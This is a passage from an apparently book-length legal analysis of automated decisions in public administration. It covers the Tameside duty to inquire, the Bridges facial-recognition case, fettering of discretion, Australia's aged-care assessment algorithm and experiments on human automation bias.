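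It can take years to establish whether a human was really involved in a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customers gave low ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers six years earlier. The CNIL, which assisted the investigation, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

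The usual reply is that a wide definition would burden officials' trivial uses of software, such as checking spelling, searching files and sorting the post. If each use required a notice and a chance to make representations, claimants would soon stop reading the notices. A right to human intervention would also add little where an official had already considered the case properly.

This is a good reason not to regulate every tool, but it does not justify making all the safeguards depend on whether a human was involved. Canada and the United States avoid much of the burden by looking at the effects of a decision. The AI Act also exempts systems on its high-risk list that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. But the developer of a tool that summarises asylum interviews could claim this exemption by calling the summary "preparatory", even though an omission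 might lead officials to refuse someone protection.

It would help to treat human intervention as a separate safeguard from notice and a chance to reply. Human intervention mainly remedies decisions that nobody considered. Telling a claimant that a flag played a part, and letting her answer it, is useful even if a conscientious officer made the decision, because that officer may not know about the loan for the funeral either. The AI Act will require notice for high-risk systems that only assist officials. British data-protection law could require the same for significant decisions without extending the duty to tools such as spell-checkers.

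## Finding out whether an output can be relied on

An officer may have the file, plenty of time and full authority to override the fraud flag, and still not know whether the flag is reliable. English law requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it makes a decision. Lawyers call this the duty to inquire, or the *Tameside* duty, after a dispute about grammar schools.

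### The minister and the 240 school places

In 1975 the council in Tameside, near Manchester, planned to end selection by ability at its five grammar schools. The opposition won the local election in May 1976 and decided to keep selection for the time being, which meant choosing pupils for 240 places before September. The Education Secretary could intervene only if he was satisfied that the council was acting "unreasonably". On 11 June he said that it was, and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

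In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the Secretary of State. Lord Diplock said that acting unreasonably means doing something that "no sensible authority acting with due appreciation of its responsibilities" would do. A court therefore had to consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" to answer it.

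Teachers' unions had threatened that their members would not help to select the pupils. The right question was whether this threat made it unreasonable for the council to carry on. In his letter, the minister instead complained that the selection would be improvised and of doubtful educational value. Nothing in the letter suggested he had considered whether head teachers would keep refusing if he let the plan go ahead. One experienced witness thought that a panel of 20 teachers could fill the places in a week.

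People now cite the case for the duty to gather information, but Lord Diplock preferred to decide it on the ground that the minister had asked the wrong question. Officials can make the same mistake with a fraud flag. The first question under regulation 44 is whether an issue about entitlement appears to arise. An officer who instead asks whether the claimant is high risk has asked the wrong question, and even excellent information about the model will not correct that error.

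### How much inquiry the law demands

Later courts have set a fairly low standard. In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd v The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), the High Court considered whether the Justice Secretary should have consulted the public about where to rebury Richard III. The campaigners who brought the case argued that he had not informed himself properly before leaving in place a licence for reburial in Leicester.

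The High Court ruled against the campaigners. It held that the authority decides how to inquire and how far to go, and that a judge should not step in merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. A court first establishes what the decision-maker knew, then considers whether any reasonable decision-maker could have gone ahead without finding out more. The missing information has to be so central that the decision is irrational without it. The minister already knew the rival arguments for Leicester and York, and the campaigners could not name any significant fact he had missed.

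How much an authority needs to know also depends on how much discretion it has. In *Balajigari and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), the Home Office had refused people leave to remain because the earnings they declared to it did not match their tax returns. According to Huq, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. This helps a claimant when the rules say an officer "may" suspend a payment, because that word gives the officer discretion.

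*Procedural Fairness/Tameside Duty* (Goudie, 2019) discusses a stricter rule from the same case. An authority that is inclined to decide against someone for dishonesty must tell them clearly what it suspects and let them respond. Judges decide for themselves whether it did so fairly, not just whether it acted reasonably. If an officer treats a claimant as dishonest because a model flagged her, she may therefore have a stronger case if nobody told her of the suspicion than if nobody tested the model. But giving her a hearing does not protect the next person the model wrongly flags.

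### Does the inquiry have to reach the model?

An officer could ordinarily satisfy the duty to inquire by checking bank statements and ringing the claimant. Huq argues that where an AI system materially influences the decision, the authority should also inquire into whether the system is suitable for the task and reliable at it. How far this inquiry has to go depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

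It makes sense to demand that somebody in the authority has looked for faults in a model, even though officials routinely rely on doctors' reports and tax records they have not tested. An official can ring the doctor, who has professional standards to meet, and a mistake in one report affects one patient, whereas a fault in a model affects everyone it misclassifies.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary rationality standard is searching enough for this. According to Huq, Craig suggests that courts should review a decision more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate. If an authority relies substantially on an output, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

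If DWP had never tested the model behind the fraud flag, it could well lose under either approach. Now suppose it had tested the model on a large sample of claims but had not looked separately at self-employed people, whose earnings vary from month to month. A self-employed claimant challenges the suspension of his payment. Under the ordinary standard, DWP wins if a reasonable department could have thought the general test sufficient, and one probably could. A judge applying Craig's closer review could find the test inadequate and rule for the claimant. The disagreement therefore matters most where an authority has tested its model, but not very well, and this may well be the most common situation.

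The gap between the two may be narrower in practice. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* notes that courts already apply the rationality standard more or less intensely depending on context, and that claimants have won *Tameside* arguments about planning, homelessness, tax and the housing of asylum seekers. Still, the ordinary standard leaves an authority considerable room to judge its own tests, and an authority that has paid for a system has a reason to judge them leniently.

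### Relevant and irrelevant considerations

Information about a system can also matter under a second rule. An official must consider whatever the statute requires, expressly or by implication, and must disregard what is clearly irrelevant to it. The official may consider or leave aside anything in between. The fraud flag seems to fall in this middle group, because Regulation 44 does not mention it but a well-tested flag has some bearing on whether an issue arises.

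Kazim and Tomlinson's *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes how an official can break this rule without noticing. If a system leaves out a relevant fact when it calculates a risk score, an official who relies on the score alone leaves it out too. Even when the score is accurate, an official can focus on it so much that they overlook other relevant facts. Courts had not yet applied these principles to such cases when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, but Sales has since made the second point in his lecture.

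All three also warn about using an output to support a decision it was not meant for. Suppose an officer found a score from DWP's advances model on an old file and used it to decide whether to suspend the claimant's main Universal Credit payment. The score is an estimate about one past request for an advance and may have no bearing on whether the claimant is entitled to Universal Credit today. The officer would probably be taking an irrelevant matter into account or, as Kazim and Tomlinson also suggest, making an error of fact.

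This kind of misuse can arise without any change to the model or to what the officer sees on screen. A threshold that suits a flag leading only to a phone call is far too low if managers later allow officers to stop payments based on the same flag.

Sales lists four matters, taken from the legal scholar Marion Oswald, that courts should expect the human decision-maker to have considered. One is whether the inputs are relevant, meaning that somebody can explain and justify how each one relates to the purpose of the decision. Rotterdam's fraud model used caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, which seems hard to justify.

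Officials also need to know how the system performs in live use. Amsterdam's retrained model looked fair until the city tried it on real applications. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a current British example. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral, about 1,200 cases a month. It has published no figure for the summaries' accuracy, though it may have measured this privately. Caseworkers need to know how accurate the summaries are because a barred person commits an offence by seeking such work.

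Officials should also consider how much weight to give factors outside the system. For the benefits officer, these include the neighbour's loan for a funeral and the rent due on Monday.

Oswald's remaining point is that a model can find a pattern without showing what causes it. For example, a model might find that fraud is more common among claimants who have recently moved house, even though moving does not cause fraud. Perhaps some fraudsters use short-term addresses, but people also move to escape a violent partner, and the model would raise their scores too. People who do not know why a pattern exists cannot tell when it will stop holding.

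These are sensible things to check, although a judge's lecture does not bind any court. The phrase "human decision-maker" is a problem because an individual officer cannot measure a model's live accuracy, and the staff who review advances do not know that a model made the referral. It would be odd if that made their decisions unlawful. A better reading is that the authority as a whole must have considered all four matters, and the officer must consider the outside factors in each case.

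### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Software from an outside supplier compared each face with a watchlist of wanted people and others of interest to the police, and alerted an officer when it found a likely match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had captured his face twice in Cardiff, took the force to court.

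In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Bridges won in the Court of Appeal on several grounds. The most important here was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased against women or ethnic minorities, though he did not claim that it was. The court agreed with him and rejected several excuses that other authorities might use.

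The lower court had been impressed that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers. More fundamentally, checking each match did not show the force whether its software was biased.

The force also had statistics. A constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and had seen no bias. He classed 98.5% of the people who set off false alerts, or about 205 of the 208, as "white north European". But judging bias also required knowing how many people in each group had walked past the cameras. Nobody knew, because the system immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match.

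Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system had scanned 205,000 white north European faces and produced a false alert for one in 1,000. If it had scanned 6,000 other faces, the three false alerts among them would be one in 2,000, or half that rate. If it had scanned only 600, they would be one in 200, or five times that rate. The constable's figures fit both possibilities. His figures for women were not reassuring even at first sight, since 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men, although a number of the false alerts for women involved just two people with very generic features.

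The judges accepted that the force could not recover the deleted data, and deleting it protected people's privacy. They still thought the software needed testing. The force could, for example, have arranged a trial on photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity it already knew.

The supplier regarded details of the faces it had used for training as commercially sensitive and would not release them. One of its managers told the court that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. An expert witness for Bridges said that this was not enough to rule out bias. The Court of Appeal thought the supplier's secrecy "may be understandable", but held that the police owed the equality duty and could not delegate it. It did not help the police that the project was only a trial, because the judges thought that a trial is, if anything, when an authority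 most needs to gather this information.

The court made no finding that the software was biased. It decided the point under the equality duty, not under *Tameside*, and found that the force had not "done all that they reasonably could". That standard is much tougher than irrationality, so something like Craig's closer review already exists for bias by race, sex and the other characteristics that the Equality Act protects. Self-employment is not one of them, so the self-employed claimant has to rely on *Tameside*.

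Nationality counts as part of race under the Act, so DWP has to consider what to do about the difference in referral rates it found in its advances model.

Authorities may object that they cannot see inside a supplier's product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) partly supports this objection. The committee of MPs and peers found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often not best placed to identify the risks. That is a good argument for putting duties on developers as well. But an authority, unlike the claimant, can refuse to buy a system that it is not allowed to test.

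### Questions to ask before relying on an output

The table restates these rules as questions for an authority like DWP. The authority needs to answer most of them before the system goes live, and officers should not have to work out the answers themselves.

| Question | Who can answer it | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law require us to decide, and how does this output help? | Lawyers and policy staff | "It shows who is high risk." |
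| What did the builders design and test the system to do, and is that how we use it? | The manager who owns the system | "It's a fraud model, so it works for anything to do with fraud." |
| What goes into it, and why is each input relevant? | Analysts, with the supplier | "The supplier says that's confidential." |
| How often is it wrong on our own recent cases? | Analysts who monitor live use | "It was 90% accurate in the sales demonstration." |
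| Does it make more mistakes about some groups, and how do we know? | Analysts, and the senior manager who approved its use | "An officer checks every case, and nobody has noticed a problem." |
| Why do these inputs predict the result, and could the pattern mislead us? | Analysts together with experienced caseworkers | "The correlation is very strong." |
| What could matter in this case that the system does not take into account? | The officer | "Nothing. It has the whole file." |

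Officers need the answers in a form they can use. A single page could explain what "high risk" means, what share of recent flags turned out to be right, which facts the model leaves out and what officers must not use the flag for. If an authority deliberately keeps officers unaware of a model, their managers need that page instead.

The answers also go out of date. The supplier in the Court of Appeal case typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and a test of last year's version may not apply to this year's. The equality duty is continuing, so the public body needs to ask the question about groups again after each update. It also needs to ask the second question again whenever a manager uses an existing score for a new purpose.

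The effort put into checking an output should grow with its influence and the harm a mistake would do. A tool that sorts the post does not need all these checks, but stopping somebody's only income calls for close to the most thorough checking.

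## Deciding the individual case and departing from the output

An officer who knows how often the fraud flag is right still has to decide whether to suspend Friday's payment. Suppose DWP has told the officer that 27% of recent flags were right. The officer phones the claimant, hears that the "undeclared income" was a neighbour's loan for a funeral, and believes the explanation. But a manager has told the team to suspend every flagged claim. If the officer obeys, a court could quash the suspension, because regulation 44 lets the Secretary of State choose whether to suspend, and the manager's instruction removes that choice.

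### Fettering and dictation

The leading English case on fettering is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A 1966 Act let the Board of Trade make grants towards new equipment, but the Board had a rule against funding items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and got no grant for them because each cost just under £20. The House of Lords ruled for the government, holding that an authority may have a rule this precise, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

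One of the judges, Viscount Dilhorne, questioned the point of listening to arguments for applications that the policy was bound to defeat. His doubt was reasonable in that case, because nobody disputed the price of the gas cylinders and the company could only argue that the policy was a bad one. Listening is more useful when a system has flagged a claim as possible fraud, because the claimant may know something that shows the flag is wrong. But a claimant may never learn about the flag, whereas British Oxygen knew about the £25 rule and could argue against it.

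DWP could therefore tell officers that they should normally suspend a payment after a well-tested flag, but not that they must do so whatever the claimant tells them. The two instructions can look the same from outside because both lead to many suspensions. Checking how often officers depart from the usual decision sometimes helps to distinguish them. In a 1995 case about student grants in Warwickshire, none of some 300 appeals over three years had succeeded, and this counted against the council. If officers had never overridden a flag that is wrong 73% of the time, a judge could reasonably count that against DWP too.

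An official can also err by letting somebody else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister, who decided such planning appeals, had a policy of refusing them unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The Minister of Agriculture objected, so the housing minister refused. Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal because the housing minister had made his colleague's objection decisive and so, in the judge's words, "it was not he who made the decision". The housing minister was entitled to have a policy of protecting farmland and to give his colleague's advice great weight.

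The reasoning in *Lavender* still applies if a risk score replaces the Minister of Agriculture. It fits best where the score comes from outside the authority, for instance from a supplier that set the threshold. Where DWP built the model and chose the threshold, fettering is the better description, because the department has bound itself. A claimant rarely needs to choose between the two, because a court can quash the decision on either ground.

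Both rules protect a discretion that already exists. Neither prevents a legislature from replacing the discretion with a formula.

### The American rule that the decider must hear

American courts approached the problem through the right to a hearing. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading their evidence and arguments, relying instead on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", and that the agents were therefore entitled to have their complaint examined.

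Chief Justice Hughes used "hear" to mean that whoever made the decision had to consider the evidence, though an examiner could take it and staff could sift and analyse it. An official could presumably use an AI summary of a long interview on the same terms as a colleague's notes. Hughes did not specify how much of the original evidence the decision-maker had to read.

The agents then tried to prove their complaint. The Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had read parts of the record, which ran to more than 10,000 pages, to get its general sense. The agents won in 1938 on a different point. Wallace then made a new order, and their lawyers questioned him at length about that order too. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the trial court should never have allowed this questioning. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how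 he reached his judgment, and that administrators deserve the same respect.

Together the two rulings require an official to consider the evidence but normally prevent the person affected from asking whether the official did, so people can rarely prove a breach. The restriction has some merit, because senior officials would otherwise spend much of their time giving evidence about their own thoughts, and would learn to give good answers. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A claimant who merely suspects that an officer clicked "approve" without looking will seldom have such evidence.

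Software may make rubber-stamping easier to prove, because many case-handling systems record how long each file was open. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the private health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused in bulk under an automated system. Cigna disputed the report. A log like that would make it unnecessary to ask the doctors what they were thinking. But the organisation using the system controls the log, and an outsider may need a court order to see it.

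### When applicants argue that the software decided

Canadian visa applicants have argued that Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool, made the decision in their cases. The immigration department built Chinook to show officers many applications at once and help them write notes and reasons for refusal. The department says Chinook does not use AI or decide anything.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen challenged an officer's refusal of a work permit to start an elevator business, arguing that AI, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which the department did not concede, but thought this made no difference. The court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and to hold otherwise would "elevate process over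 substance".

This approach works where the reasons deal with the applicant's own evidence, because a bad refusal then fails regardless of who drafted it. It works less well where the reasons are stock sentences. Language models can draft fluent refusals, so good reasons are becoming weaker evidence that an officer thought about the application. If the law gives the decision to an officer, whether an officer made it is surely a matter of substance.

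The government won both cases, although Justice Brown looked mainly at the decision itself and the majority in *Pintarich* looked for a mental process behind the unread tax letter.

Other Federal Court judges have generally followed *Haghshenas*, and applicants who complain only that an officer used Chinook tend to lose. They do better by showing that the officer's reasons did not address important evidence, an argument that would work just as well if the officer had not used Chinook.

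### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

If the law gives officials no discretion, they have none to fetter. This is roughly the position of the assessors who visit older Australians to work out how much care they need at home.

The Support at Home program began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. Its eight ongoing funding levels initially ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor records a person's answers and test results in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinical tests, used where needed. Assessors had used earlier versions since 2024. An algorithm turns the entries into a funding level, and a delegate, someone who holds the department's legal power to decide, then approves that level.

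The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes how the algorithm works. The algorithm first uses the answers to identify what the person can do, then takes account of how well their needs are being met, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's case more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. This last stage uses regression equations, formulas that multiply each factor by a weight estimated from past cases and add up the results. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the algorithm "rules-based", which is accurate, though some of the rules came from data. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person should get the funding.

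The day before the program began, the department told the organisations that employ assessors when assessors could override the result. Assessors could do so to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4, a step worth nearly A$8,000 a year. The software still has an override button and prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

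#### The department's reasons

The department told assessors that it was following "clear legal guidance". Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and, in the department's view, does not let anyone approve a different one. If that is right, it settles what an assessor may do today, but it does not explain why the government wanted such a rule, and a minister can amend the Rules much more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. The legal position may also be less clear than the department suggested. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the Rules set out the first two stages of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. A lawyer for an older person might ask how those equations can bind a delegate so tightly.

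The department's main policy reason was that people with similar needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious reason, because professionals can differ widely over the same case. The department has also pointed out that money for aged care is limited, so a generous assessor in one town may lengthen the wait for people in another.

To show that the algorithm could be trusted with this, the department cited the data behind it, from more than 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, had reviewed those data, mainly to consider whether they were fit for building a system that would work alongside people's funding decisions. It described the department's freedom to keep a human decision-maker as an important limitation of its opinion, and it did not examine whether the system would perform well enough without one. It also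 found that fewer than 3% of people in the trial, or about 660, had taken the test for depression, and the same was true of each of two tests for incontinence. Most people probably did not need those tests, but even a large trial can include few people with a particular combination of problems, and an override would matter most for those people.

Finally, the department argued that assessors still use clinical judgement when they fill in the questionnaire. But judging how well a woman can climb stairs is different from judging whether level 3 is enough for her. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department also blamed inappropriate results on the people entering the answers. This puts assessors in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for results they are not allowed to correct.

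Some criticism of the tool is also overstated. An article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They may not, because independent errors partly cancel out when a formula adds several measurements. The article's stronger objection is that no study has examined how well the results predict the services people go on to receive and how they fare.

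#### The Ombudsman and the Senate

An older person can ask the department to reconsider a level within 28 days. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 more had no legal standing. The 59% rate can't be applied to all results, because people with bad results are more likely to ask for a review. It is also unclear how often reviewers disagreed with the algorithm itself. If the Rules bind reviewers as they bind delegates, many of the changes presumably came from correcting the answers the algorithm used.

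The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026 and reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). This finding does not necessarily mean that the department acted unlawfully, and current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, by contrast, the law gave officials a discretion that the software did not account for.

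Much of the October report concerned secrecy. The department had not adequately explained how answers lead to results, and the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the regression equations had insisted that the algorithm was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, since even a simple formula is opaque to people who are not allowed to see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

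The department defended its testing by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that both sets of assessments predated the current tool and the new Act. The Ombudsman's own investigation did not measure the tool's error rate or judge whether its results made clinical sense. So the finding is about how the department ran the system and leaves open whether assessors' own choices would be more accurate.

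The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases upwards. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

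A Senate committee's interim report in November called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals or residential homes too early. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had similarly listed flaws in the tool, long waits and fees among the things speeding up older people's decline. With several causes involved, it is hard to know how much of the harm an override would prevent.

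Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, has introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. The bill passed the Senate, but Aged Care Insite reports that it stalled when the Labor government moved to shut down debate.

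### Equal treatment and the individual case

In the dispute over aged care, treating people as individuals can be part of treating them equally. Equal treatment means treating people alike when they are alike in the ways that matter, and an algorithm's output can reflect only the differences covered by its questionnaire. Suppose two widows give identical answers. Each has a daughter next door who cooks and helps with the shower, but one of the daughters is moving overseas next month. Because the algorithm's output depends on how well needs are *currently* being met, it may well put both women on the same level. An assessor who notices the difference and acts on it would treat them more equally.

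Overrides can also produce inequality. A confident family may persuade an assessor to add a level, while someone who lives alone and says that she manages gets the level the algorithm assigned. Assessors would rarely override downwards with the person sitting in front of them, although critics have complained that the tool gives some people too much and others too little. Within a fixed budget, this generosity leaves less money for people the assessor never meets.

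But banning overrides does not remove this discretion. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low may be tempted to record that a man "needs help" with dressing when he manages slowly by himself. The department can count overrides but has no easy way to count answers altered in this way. If many assessors do this, the ban makes funding less consistent while the statistics look better, and clients whose assessors answer honestly lose out.

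### Choosing an override rule

An authority can let officials override the output freely, require them to give reasons, make them refer the case to someone senior, or forbid overrides altogether. The law may limit this choice. If legislation gives a discretion, as regulation 44 does, the authority cannot forbid overrides without fettering that discretion. The authority can usually decide which of its officials will exercise the discretion, so a rule that sends disputed cases to a senior officer is normally lawful.

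**No override** suits an entitlement that the legislature meant to define by a formula, such as the £16,000 capital limit. People get the same answer everywhere, and nobody has to plead for it. For this to be fair, outsiders must be able to check the formula, and people need a quick way to correct the facts. Outsiders could not check the IAT's formula when it began. The legislature or minister should also adopt such a rule openly. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion over hours of home care with an algorithm, and some disabled people lost much of their care. A state judge struck down the change in 2018 because the state had not given proper public notice, so the state could still adopt a similar rule with better notice.

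**Free override** is the quickest arrangement, and it works well when a mistaken override does little damage and can be reversed. The benefits officer who lets Friday's payment go out is an example, because DWP can continue its enquiries and try to recover the money later. But the authority learns nothing from the override. If 400 officers each ignore the flag whenever a claimant mentions a funeral, nobody may notice that the model misclassifies loans as income.

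If officers must give reasons when they override an output, the authority can read those reasons and change the model, and the person affected can challenge a reason that is wrong. But if officers have to write a paragraph to disagree and need only click to agree, those with a long queue will agree more than they should. The department plans to monitor overrides through its contracts. This would put similar pressure on assessors if they regained a real discretion, because their employers would want to keep the contract. An authority can reduce the pressure by asking for a sentence of explanation whether the officer agrees or disagrees with the output, at least where the decision does serious harm.

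**Referral to a senior officer** keeps departures consistent, because a small group can compare cases and develop a shared approach. But if assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the resulting 10,000 cases, or about 40 every working day, would occupy at least 11 full-time staff at two hours each. That seems affordable for a program this size. The larger problem is that the senior officer has never met the person. The maxim from *Morgan* is a good guide here, so the senior officer should get the assessor's evidence and opinion as well as the answers that the algorithm has already used.

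The review route planned for January 2027 is a form of referral, and it could be too narrow, depending on how the government defines "exceptional circumstances". A man who gets level 3 when he needs level 4 loses nearly A$8,000 worth of help a year, yet his circumstances may not be exceptional. The Ombudsman's proposed test could be too broad. Almost any older person would be better off with more funding, so "best interests" could justify an override in nearly every case. "Clinically inappropriate" is the better half of the test, because the assessor would have to explain why the level does not fit the person's needs.

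For aged care, a combination would probably work best. Assessors could recommend a move of one level up or down, with written reasons that the delegate considers, and a senior clinician could decide any larger move. The department could publish how often overrides happen and in which direction. If overrides raised the average level beyond what the budget allows, the government would have to decide openly whether to lower the amounts for everyone or spend more. Separate testing would be needed to find out whether the overrides made funding more accurate.

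## What experiments show about automation bias

Even an officer with a good reason to override a fraud flag may still follow it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996 as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kazim and Tomlinson note that researchers still use this definition widely.

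Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows a system's advice, as when the officer suspends an honest claimant's payment because of the flag, without opening the bank statements that explain the money. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did, as when an officer pays an unflagged claim although a statement in the file shows £40,000 in savings. An official also makes an omission error by never learning why an asylum applicant corrected a date, because the AI summary left the reason out. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no output for the official to disagree with.

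To test for automation bias, experimenters set up cases in which the system is wrong and the participant has the information to see the error. They do this because a careful officer can weigh everything and still be mistaken, so a wrong decision alone does not prove automation bias.

### Students, pilots and a faulty aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulator while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Each student faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 events, wrong prompts for six and none for the other six.

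| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events when the aid gave no prompt (out of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed (out of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, and only one student followed none of them. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

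Students without the aid did better when it failed, but students with the aid did better over all 100 events, as Skitka shows in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The abstract of the published study states more generally that students without the aid outperformed those with it. The overall result counts every event equally, so it would be misleading if the few events people missed were the serious ones.

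The students also added little to the aid. A student who followed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. Students with the aid scored 88.67 on average, and a student who used both the prompts and the gauges could have scored 100.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights and a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

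In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If officials do the same, an officer could sincerely claim to have seen evidence supporting a flag when the file contained none. The pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

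By 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had reviewed 74 studies from fields including aviation and healthcare. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, the reviewers concluded that automation bias appeared to be "a fairly robust and generic effect".

### Doctors and wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

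Experience helped, but the experts still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because correct suggestions presumably improved the first figure in each pair. Other clinicians did better in a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine. They accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, so they presumably caught most of the errors.

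There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced language model for diagnosis, even when its advice was wrong. The trial shows that the bias can occur with language models, but not that it is stronger than with a score or an alert. Many people suspect that fluent, confident prose makes the bias stronger, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

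A draft refusal letter could increase or reduce automation bias among officials. It gives arguments as well as a conclusion, and the arguments may persuade an officer who would have questioned a flag with no explanation. But the letter also contains specific statements about the claimant, which the officer can check against the file.

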